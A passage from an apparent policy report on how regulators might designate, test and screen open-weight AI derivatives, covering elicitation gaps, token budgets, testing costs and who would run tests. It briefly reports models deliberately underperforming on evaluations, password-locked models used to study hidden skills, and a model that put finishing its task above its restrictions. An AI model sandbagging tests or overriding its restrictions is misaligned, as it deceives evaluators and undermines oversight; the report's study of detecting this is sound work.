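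It is also unclear where a system ends. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates an operation's risk, and two others use that estimate to adjust the anaesthetic and the ward alarms. A routine update to the first program can make the other two less reliable, even though nobody has changed them. An agent that calls other companies' models and tools raises the same difficulty.

Sun and colleagues advise lawmakers not to stretch the word "model" to cover such cases. A law meant to cover systems should, in their view, say so in a separate provision. For a backstop, that provision could let the regulator designate a set of weights together with any scaffold of a described type, such as one that lets the model run code and start copies of itself. The designation would then still apply if the team rewrote its program. The regulator would have to write the description broadly enough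 to last, which would make it less precise.

### Designating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by regulating the company. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They took no position on how strict the duties should be, which could range from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive.

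They compare AI developers to banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make the drug riskier, so regulators can approve it as a product. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. AI services are like the bank's products because a developer can change the weights, the scaffold or the safeguards at any time after release.

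Under their scheme, a covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities in the models and systems it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new scaffold would make no legal difference. The scheme would also cover problems that no test of a model can detect, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff.

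For large developers this is a convincing answer to premise 3. The Astra adapter would be reportable if it brought a large enough gain, and so would a further round of training on an existing model. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle that with methods they already use in banking and bankruptcy law, and an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

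The five-person team, however, would fall far short of the $1 billion spending threshold. Its fine-tuning cost about $42,000, so it would have to repeat the run nearly 24,000 times in a year to reach that amount. Even a run on the scale of R1-Zero's would cost only $840,000. The base developer might not qualify either, since 6 × 10^24 FLOP costs only about $4 million at the same prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrid triggers, which would cover any company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP or spent $100 million on training one, but neither the team nor its base developer meets those thresholds. A spending threshold low enough to include the team would also cover most AI start-ups, which the high threshold is meant to protect.

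Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the gap, writing that entity-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for what should cover the rest, but suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

In a footnote, they come close to proposing a capability trigger. They say it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model or system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, as long as lawmakers proceed with caution. Such a rule could cover the five-person team because it has no spending threshold. It would also apply to the team's weights and agent program together, so no one would have to decide whether last week's update had produced a new model.

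However, their main text contains a strong objection to it. If finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. That incentive is weaker for a large company that is already covered because of its spending. It is strongest for a small modifier, which has no duties until someone finds the capability and which nobody else is watching.

Putting the duty on the base developer would avoid relying on the modifier. Williams and colleagues, who count anyone who fine-tunes or scaffolds another company's model as a downstream developer, expect some regulation of base developers to be necessary. Base developers could, for instance, limit what customers can change. But they can't foresee every modification, and they have little control once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues would therefore have governments monitor modifiers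 and hold narrow, direct duties in reserve for those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

For large developers, the company is the best thing to regulate, and spending is a workable way to choose which companies to cover. For small modifiers, the footnote's version is the most promising because it tests the whole system and places the duties on whoever controls it. A modifier that runs its derivative as a service could then be required to retest at fixed intervals and whenever it expects the changes since the last tested version to matter. If the maker has posted a derivative online and abandoned it, there is no operator to retest it, so only the weights can be designated.

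## What it takes to find a model's best performance

Premise 4 is that someone can test whatever the regulator has chosen to test, whether a file of weights or a whole agent, well enough at a bearable cost. A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If the five-person team's agent finishes an eight-hour engineering job, it can do the job, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given it a confusing instruction, a broken tool or too little time.

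Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best on a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test score and what it could achieve with better elicitation. Testers can measure part of this gap by improving their elicitation and seeing how much the score rises, but they can't measure all of it because nobody knows the model's best possible performance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a set of hacking tasks with different token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. An eight-hour warning line on those tasks would fall between the two, so whether the law covered these models would depend on the tester's token budget.

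### Practice tasks and test tasks

In METR's (2024) example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, testers divide their tasks into a development set, on which they can improve the agent as much as they like, and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement. Without that separation, they might tune the agent to the test tasks, and the score would be too high.

After each round on the development set, someone reads the records of the failed runs to find out why they failed. METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures from real ones in its guidelines on elicitation. Running out of tokens, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the Joint Research Centre's tests, looks like a spurious failure. Testers can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. If a model designs a hopeless experiment, the failure is real. Testers should try to prevent real failures by improving the agent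 on the development tasks, but they must count any that occur in the final test. METR allows either treatment for failures that are hard to classify, so two careful teams could follow the same guidelines and report different scores.

### Prompts, tools and the scaffold

The easiest improvements come from better prompts and tools. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that get the model to plan or break up a task, and access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. The system can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI warns that these methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. This makes it harder to test thousands of derivatives, because a setup that works for one may not work for the next.

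An older METR experiment shows how much test results depend on the training a model has had before testers receive it. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded about 5% of the time. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, which picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

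Those models are long out of date, but a derivative can still reach testers in either condition. If its modifier trained it well for agent work, the testers may find little further capability. If the modifier trained it on narrow data and damaged its ability to use tools, the testers would have to repair the damage before the score was very informative.

Elaborate scaffolds don't reliably improve performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter. But Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that helper agents, a memory and an offline library of papers made no difference on an earlier set of open mathematical conjectures. Testers have to try several scaffolds to find out whether an elaborate one helps.

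### The token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

Scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on hard mathematics, command-line tasks and a broad exam of expert knowledge. On software engineering, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, so testing with a small budget probably understates a derivative's skill at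 research engineering.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually benefit more from large budgets. A regulator that reused last year's test settings could therefore underestimate this year's derivatives, even if those settings were generous at the time.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on its hacking tasks rose with the logarithm of compute, the pattern Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derived. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed them.

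A small token budget lowers performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A regulator testing whether a model can work alone for a long time therefore has to use the tasks that a small budget is most likely to cut short.

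### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of solving the task at least once.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because some tasks are beyond a model's ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run but only eight in total, so four were solved both times. After 32 runs of GPT-5 on a larger set, Epoch AI concluded that another hundred attempts would not uncover a "gold mine" of further problems the model could solve. Repeated runs therefore reveal some hidden ability, but mostly in the early attempts.

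McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, both with and without telling it whether each answer was correct. Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, and the feedback mattered most on the expert exam and one of the software benchmarks. In practice, such feedback is available only where something can check the result, so a test that always provides it may overstate what the model can do on tasks without such a check.

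Testers also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. METR's protocol averages them, because METR is concerned with jobs made up of dozens of routine steps. A model that succeeds at each step 10% of the time would complete both of two steps only 1% of the time. For a single harmful act, one success in a hundred attempts might be enough. METR still advises against a threshold based on whether a model "ever" succeeds, since the result would depend heavily on luck and testers could keep rerunning the test until they got the result they wanted.

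### Fine-tuning for the task

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model for a particular job, so testers who skip fine-tuning will underestimate the performance a determined modifier could get. METR's protocol includes fine-tuning. In the GPT-4 experiment, METR could use only OpenAI's restricted fine-tuning service, and it thought full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results. Testers of an open-weight derivative would have that access.

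With enough fine-tuning, though, testers teach a model a new skill rather than uncover one it already has. If they spent $42,000 training the team's derivative on more worked solutions, they would create another derivative. Its score would show what the next modifier could build, which would help a regulator decide how closely to watch a base model. It would be weak evidence against the five-person team, which released a different model. A rule would have to limit how much fine-tuning testers may do and specify whether the result counts for the released model or only as a warning about later derivatives.

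### When testers can stop

One question in METR's protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. If a team at an AI developer works for a month without getting much more out of a model, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make large gains without a major effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make such gains easy.

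A mild version of this happened to Epoch AI, which keeps a set of unsolved mathematics problems for testing models. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, with getting the first solution to one of these problems, from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then reproduced the result in its own scaffold, where three other models also solved the problem at least some of the time.

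Developers of open-weight models can never be quite sure they have found a model's best performance. Redwood Research is a group that studies how to contain dangerous AI. Its paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that developers test with people and models at least as capable as the likely attackers. But it acknowledges that no developer can match the capability of the whole machine-learning research community, which is roughly who can work on published weights.

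METR and AISI differ on how many tokens are enough, mainly because models changed between their studies. METR's 2024 rule was to budget at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour task would need at least $1,600 per attempt, although an agent may finish for much less. METR saw little point in going far beyond this because agents at the time made poor use of extra compute. AISI found that by November 2025, new models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow on hacking tasks.

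AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve stops getting harder as its token budget grows. Irregular, a security firm that worked with AISI, offers another guide, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. The most economical budget is the one with the lowest cost per success, but someone who badly wants one success would pay more, so a regulator should probably test with a larger budget.

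Sometimes even a test with a large token limit doesn't show a model's best performance. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

### What the testing costs

The Joint Research Centre study by Hobbhahn and colleagues suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. This is a ceiling for a routine test, and it is close to what ordinary agent benchmarks cost. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which is less than $2 an attempt, or about $4,400 a model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks.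 A single pass through a harder benchmark can cost more, and *EarlyEval* (2026) lists one at over $2,200 with the most expensive model.

A single attempt stays affordable even with a large token budget. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. The cost also depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a network attack with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. Since the hard-to-trace derivatives come from open-weight models, they may be among the cheaper models to run.

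These prices are approximate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that one 50-task run with a published cost of $489.29 came to $41.76 when recalculated from its token counts. The two calculations differed in how they treated text that the model had already processed and could reuse at a discount.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes an expensive benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark was created. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

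Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271, so with a $100 limit it would have solved the problem only twice.

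Epoch AI also undercounted Astra's spending. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Astra solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score because it had gone over the limit.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure Astra's elicitation gap. But it shows how quickly the result of a careful test can become a poor guide to what people can do.

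Engineers' time often costs more than running the model. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, the three days in the Joint Research Centre's rule cost $3,000, which is three times the rule's limit for running the model. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month. If that means four people for 20 working days, their labour costs $80,000 at the same rate.

Someone also has to write the tasks and find out how long they take people. Volunteers and Google DeepMind had already written 50 of Epoch AI's 68 problems in Lean, but a regulator that wanted private tasks for AI research would start with much less. If it needs 50 tasks and each takes an engineer ten days to write and debug, at $1,000 a day, the tasks would cost $500,000. If three experts then attempt each task for an average of eight hours, at $100 an hour, the human baselines add $120,000. Week-long tasks would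 raise the cost of the baselines to $600,000. AISI saves money by timing experts on a little over a third of its hacking tasks and using expert estimates for the rest, though those estimates may be too high or too low.

### A budget for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 derivatives

Suppose a light test runs one benchmark at the Joint Research Centre's ceiling and costs $4,000, with $1,000 for model runs and the rest for three days of an engineer's time. A deep test costs $300,000, with $220,000 for compute, the amount Epoch AI spent on Astra, and $80,000 for labour. This is well under METR's 2024 target of less than $2 million for one evaluation. The regulator also pays $620,000 once for the private tasks and baselines used in the deep tests. The staff columns assume 220 working days a year.

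| Derivatives tested in a year | Light tests | Engineers needed | Deep tests | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40,000 | less than 1 | $3.6 million | 4 |
| 1,000 | $4 million | 14 | $301 million | 364 |
| 100,000 | $400 million | 1,364 | $30 billion | about 36,000 |

A deep test of the team's derivative would cost about seven times as much as the team spent on fine-tuning it. Even with a model that cost a seventieth as much to run, roughly the difference between Claude Opus and DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's test, the deep test would still cost about $83,000 because of the labour. At that price, testing 100,000 derivatives would cost $8.3 billion and need as many engineers as it would with the more expensive model.

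Light tests have more room to get cheaper, since one setup may work for many derivatives of the same base model. If staff time fell to almost nothing, 100,000 light tests would cost $100 million. *EarlyEval* offers another saving by predicting how an agent's run will end and stopping it early, which largely preserves success rates and rankings. But a regulator most needs to see unexpected late successes, like those AISI saw only after 10 million tokens, and a program trained to predict ordinary outcomes could stop those runs too soon.

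### Missed dangers and false alarms

Testing in tiers, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, saves money by reserving the deep test for models that do well on a light one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 derivatives are dangerous. With a high pass mark, the light test flags 6 of them and 5% of the harmless ones. The roughly 56 deep tests cost $17 million, and four dangerous models get through. With a lower pass mark, the light test flags 9 of the 10 but also 20% of the harmless ones. The 207 deep tests then cost $62 million, and one dangerous model gets through. Catching three more dangerous models costs about $15 million each, and about 150 more developers of harmless models have to wait for a result.

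These rates are invented. Calculating the real ones would require deep-testing a sample of the models that failed the light test. A regulator should do this because it otherwise can't learn what its screen misses.

The deep test can also produce false alarms. Testers who excuse too many failures as spurious, or give the model feedback it wouldn't have in practice, will overstate what it can do. METR also errs on the side of caution when results are uncertain. If the 95% confidence interval includes the line, testers either rerun the tasks until the whole interval is below it or treat the model as above it. This caution suits a warning line better than a rule that could keep a model off the market.

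Developers may also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would use statistical analysis and whistle-blowers to detect violations. The regulator could also keep some questions secret. If the regulator used the developer's stated methods and got substantially better results, the regulator's results would count. METR suggests that outside evaluators do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report for signs of poor work. *The Elicitation Game* compares techniques for recovering hidden skills, using models trained to show those skills only when given a password.

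Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since a low score puts customers off. That should work for a company selling access to its model, but it would do little to stop a modifier who gives a derivative away and would rather avoid attention.

At these prices, a regulator could afford deep tests for a few dozen derivatives a year and light tests for perhaps a thousand. The most useful deep test would be of the base model, including some fine-tuning of the kind a modifier might try. If the base model still fell far below the threshold, most of its derivatives could go without their own tests until methods improved. If it came close, the regulator would have reason to pay for tests of the derivatives.

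## Who would test open-weight derivatives

A regulator that can pay for a thousand light tests and a few dozen deep ones still needs someone to choose the models and someone to run the tests. This is hardest once the five-person team has posted its weights, because strangers can modify them further and post the result. The team, the base developer, the site that hosts the file, a state institute or an independent evaluator could each run the tests. They differ in what they can see, what they can afford and whether they would want to find a capability that triggers regulation.

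### Two million models in families of uneven size

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranges them in family trees that link each fine-tuned model to the one it came from. The site has almost certainly grown since, so two million models is a cautious estimate for late 2026. That total includes many image, speech and other specialised models that nobody would test for skill at AI research.

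The families vary widely in size and structure. The 80,000 Llama derivatives mentioned earlier would alone make up over 4% of the 2025 total. This clustering helps regulators, because one thorough test of a popular base model gives some information about tens of thousands of derivatives. Members of a family also resemble each other more than they do other models. But the traits compared include licences, languages and model cards (the descriptions that developers post with their models), so the resemblance is weak evidence about dangerous skills.

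Some derivatives are several steps from their base model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models that people have altered at least twice. Each modifier in such a chain may use too little compute to count as the provider of a new model, even if the changes together are large. A regulator would also have to trace the chain back to find which base model's test is relevant.

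### The modifier

The team knows more about its derivative than anyone else. It has the weights, the training data and the agent program, and it knows which skill it was trying to improve. It could afford a $4,000 light test, which would add about a tenth to its fine-tuning costs, but not a $300,000 deep test.

The team has poor incentives to test because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it is better off not looking if a bad result brings legal duties. Even an honest team would mostly test the model in its own scaffold, and it can't know what other people will build around the weights.

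A more realistic duty would be to describe the derivative. In an hour or so, the team could list the base model, the kind of training, the compute used and any benchmark scores. Many modifiers don't do even that. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that model cards get shorter and use more templates and automatically generated text as models pass from one modifier to the next. An older study, *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023), found that almost 30% of the models on Hugging Face had no tags at all, so no one could sort them by type.

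People can fill in some of the missing information by hand, but this is slow. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators with a strong background in machine learning recorded whether each model was derived from another and how its developers had trained it. When the model card wasn't enough, they had to look for a research paper or a code repository.

### The base developer

The base developer can test a model before publishing its weights, while it can still decide to withhold them. The best-known example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the models to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous they could become in the hands of a capable attacker. OpenAI kept those versions private.

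One of the two study questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) was whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in either field. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuning did not bring the model to that level, even with the company's own training tools. The fine-tuned versions also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both fields.

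OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open-weight models substantially more dangerous in biology. It found that on most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might raise biological capabilities slightly but wouldn't advance the frontier much. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

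This approach suits the problem of derivatives well because OpenAI built strong derivatives itself instead of waiting for thousands of others to do so. If a company with OpenAI's staff and chips can't fine-tune a model to a dangerous level, a team with $42,000 probably can't either.

But the study covered only biology and hacking. Although its hacking work involved an agent, the results are poor evidence about whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss could run machine-learning experiments for days. A similar study for AI research would need its own training tasks and tests.

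Researchers studying a model before release cannot test training methods or scaffolds that don't exist yet, or know which other models people will combine with it. OpenAI can estimate how much better the model might become, perhaps from compute-equivalent gains, but that forecast could be badly wrong for a narrow skill. The study's conclusion needs an expiry date, or at least a new test when someone publishes a method that greatly improves similar models.

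Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the study for using a moving target and the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. The moving target is a weakness because small increases add up. If ten releases each raise the best open-weight score on a dangerous skill by two points, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the score rises by 20 points. The comparison with the High level avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on what rivals have already published.

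Transformer also reports that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since the release. That doesn't contradict the study, which assumed that attackers would alter the model. A bigger problem is that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, so a modifier can start from the model whose developer tested least.

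Cost is not a good excuse for a large developer to skip testing. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A $300,000 deep test would have cost about 0.3% of that. In summer 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

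### DeepSeek's release tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy in detail. DeepSeek places each planned release in one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
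|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Analyse how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict mitigations and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | As for L2, and document a safety margin below the red lines |

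Assessing each area separately improves on the Joint Research Centre's general score, because mediocre results elsewhere can't mask a model's unusual skill at hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test open-weight candidates without the safeguards it uses on its own service. Those safeguards don't come with the downloaded weights, as 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) explains. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

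Testing without safeguards shows how the released weights behave on someone else's computer, but not what they can do after further training, which OpenAI tried to measure. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 58, which puts it in L1. A modifier then fine-tunes DeepSeek's model to score 64. DeepSeek would have needed the committee's approval if it had made that version itself, but the modifier doesn't need anyone's approval.

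The upper limits of the lower tiers also rise when competitors release stronger models. If a rival publishes weights that score 75, every model scoring up to 75 falls into L1, where DeepSeek doesn't have to analyse its red lines. DeepSeek promises to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could offset this rise if the committee takes the cumulative figure seriously. But the committee consists of at least seven people from DeepSeek's teams, with outside experts invited when necessary, so it has the same weakness that Transformer identified at OpenAI.

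AI research isn't one of the four areas. It could fall under loss of control, but a derivative that was very good at improving other models and showed no sign of escaping control might not get a higher tier.

### The hosting platform

Hugging Face has the files, the upload records and the download counts, so it can see more of the derivatives than any government. It can require uploaders to fill in a form, make users request access before they download a model, and take files down. If a regulator finds a dangerous derivative, the platform is also best placed to look for close copies.

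A light test of 100,000 derivatives would cost the platform $400 million at the prices worked out earlier, and it has no reason to spend that on files other people gave away. It would also have to judge results in fields where even specialist institutes disagree about testing methods. Strict rules could send uploaders to other sites, leaving the platform with fewer users and the regulator with less information.

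The platform can't track derivatives that people keep on private servers or share outside its site, and it doesn't know which agent program people run around a downloaded model. It would therefore be better suited to providing information for choosing which models to test than to testing them.

### State institutes

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. The comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the most capable open-weight model when they were released.

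On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. Overall, AISI estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

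The more interesting result for derivatives is the network attack, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, a modifier might get it past that step with agent training or a better scaffold. AISI made no special effort to elicit these models' best performance, so its results are a starting point for estimating what a derivative could do.

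In the United States, CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The two institutes later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models.

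Neither institute needed the developer's permission to test the model, because anyone can download the weights. Both have expert staff and private tasks, and neither has a commercial reason to rate the model favorably. But both tested famous new releases. A derivative from an unknown team would not be a candidate for the best open-weight model in the world, so a selection rule like AISI's would exclude it. Although 22 days is fast for a careful assessment, it is slow when people can copy the file within minutes.

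The American government has also left open-weight models out of the voluntary tests that its June executive order set up. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, officials told leading American companies in August that the framework wouldn't apply to their Chinese competitors' open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as a decision to leave out open models.

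Chinese developers had little reason to join a voluntary framework. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios. The exclusion doesn't prevent CAISI from testing these models separately. But a separate CAISI report doesn't make a model a "covered frontier model", so American tests of open-weight models provide evidence but don't trigger coverage.

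This may change. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported later in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for building up evidence first, and rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Any of these plans would begin with the big Chinese releases, and a derivative made from one of them by a small American team fits awkwardly into a policy about China.

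### Independent evaluators

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, also evaluated GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, though it often completed the early stages. Irregular placed its overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable.

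So at least four organisations tested the same model. Their agreement suggests that competent testers can measure a base model's hacking ability fairly consistently. The overlap also shows that evaluators focus on well-known models, because reports on them attract readers, clients and donors. A report on the team's derivative would attract hardly any unless it found something alarming.

Chinese evaluators follow the same pattern. Fangcun AI published an independent assessment of DeepSeek 4.1 and found cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over the restrictions on it. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that open weights give outsiders more opportunity to examine a model (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, according to 程. A commission funds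 the work but makes the evaluator depend on a company that would prefer a good result.

A regulator could pay evaluators to test derivatives from its own list, so that funding doesn't determine which models are tested, though someone would still have to draw up the list. The European Commission already has the power to appoint outside experts.

### From two million models to a few dozen

The regulator can shorten the list in steps. The cheap steps use information that the platform or the modifier already has, and the expensive ones require running the model. The numbers below are invented, apart from the rounded total, but they fit the budget worked out earlier. In this example, 30 models on the site are dangerous.

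| Step | Models left | Dangerous models left |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the site | 2,000,000 | 30 |
| Keep derivatives of base models that came near the warning line in a deep test | 40,000 | 26 |
| Drop mere copies, and derivatives with irrelevant training | 8,800 | 24 |
| Keep those with high claimed scores or many downloads | 1,000 | 10 |
| Keep those that do well on a light test | 56 | 6 |

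The regulator does most of its screening by base-model strength. It tests ten leading base models in depth, including some fine-tuning like OpenAI's, and excludes the derivatives of any that stay far below the capability threshold. This step misses four dangerous derivatives because their modifiers found a method that the testers hadn't tried.

The next step is to filter the models by type of training. Half of the 40,000 are copies in another file format or at lower precision, which shouldn't add skills. Of the other 20,000, suppose 6,000 have no description of their training and 2,800 have one that mentions programming, mathematics, agent work or reinforcement learning. The regulator should keep both groups. If it dropped the undescribed models, leaving the description blank would become the easiest way to avoid a test. Keeping them gives the modifier of a harmless chatbot a reason to describe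 its training.

The funnel's third step is the most likely to miss models that should be tested. The regulator keeps a model if its maker claims a clear improvement over the base model on relevant tests, or if it has more than 10,000 downloads a month. But a maker who wants to avoid attention will claim nothing, and a model with only one user can still do harm. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since one company can download a model once and run it for a million customers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) urge policymakers to look closely at how people deploy models in practice.

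The thousand light tests cost $4 million, and the 56 deep tests about $17 million. Adding the ten base models and the private test tasks brings the total to roughly $24 million a year and about 38 engineers. With that budget and staff, the regulator finds six of the 30 dangerous models. Each step seems reasonable by itself, but together they miss the other 24.

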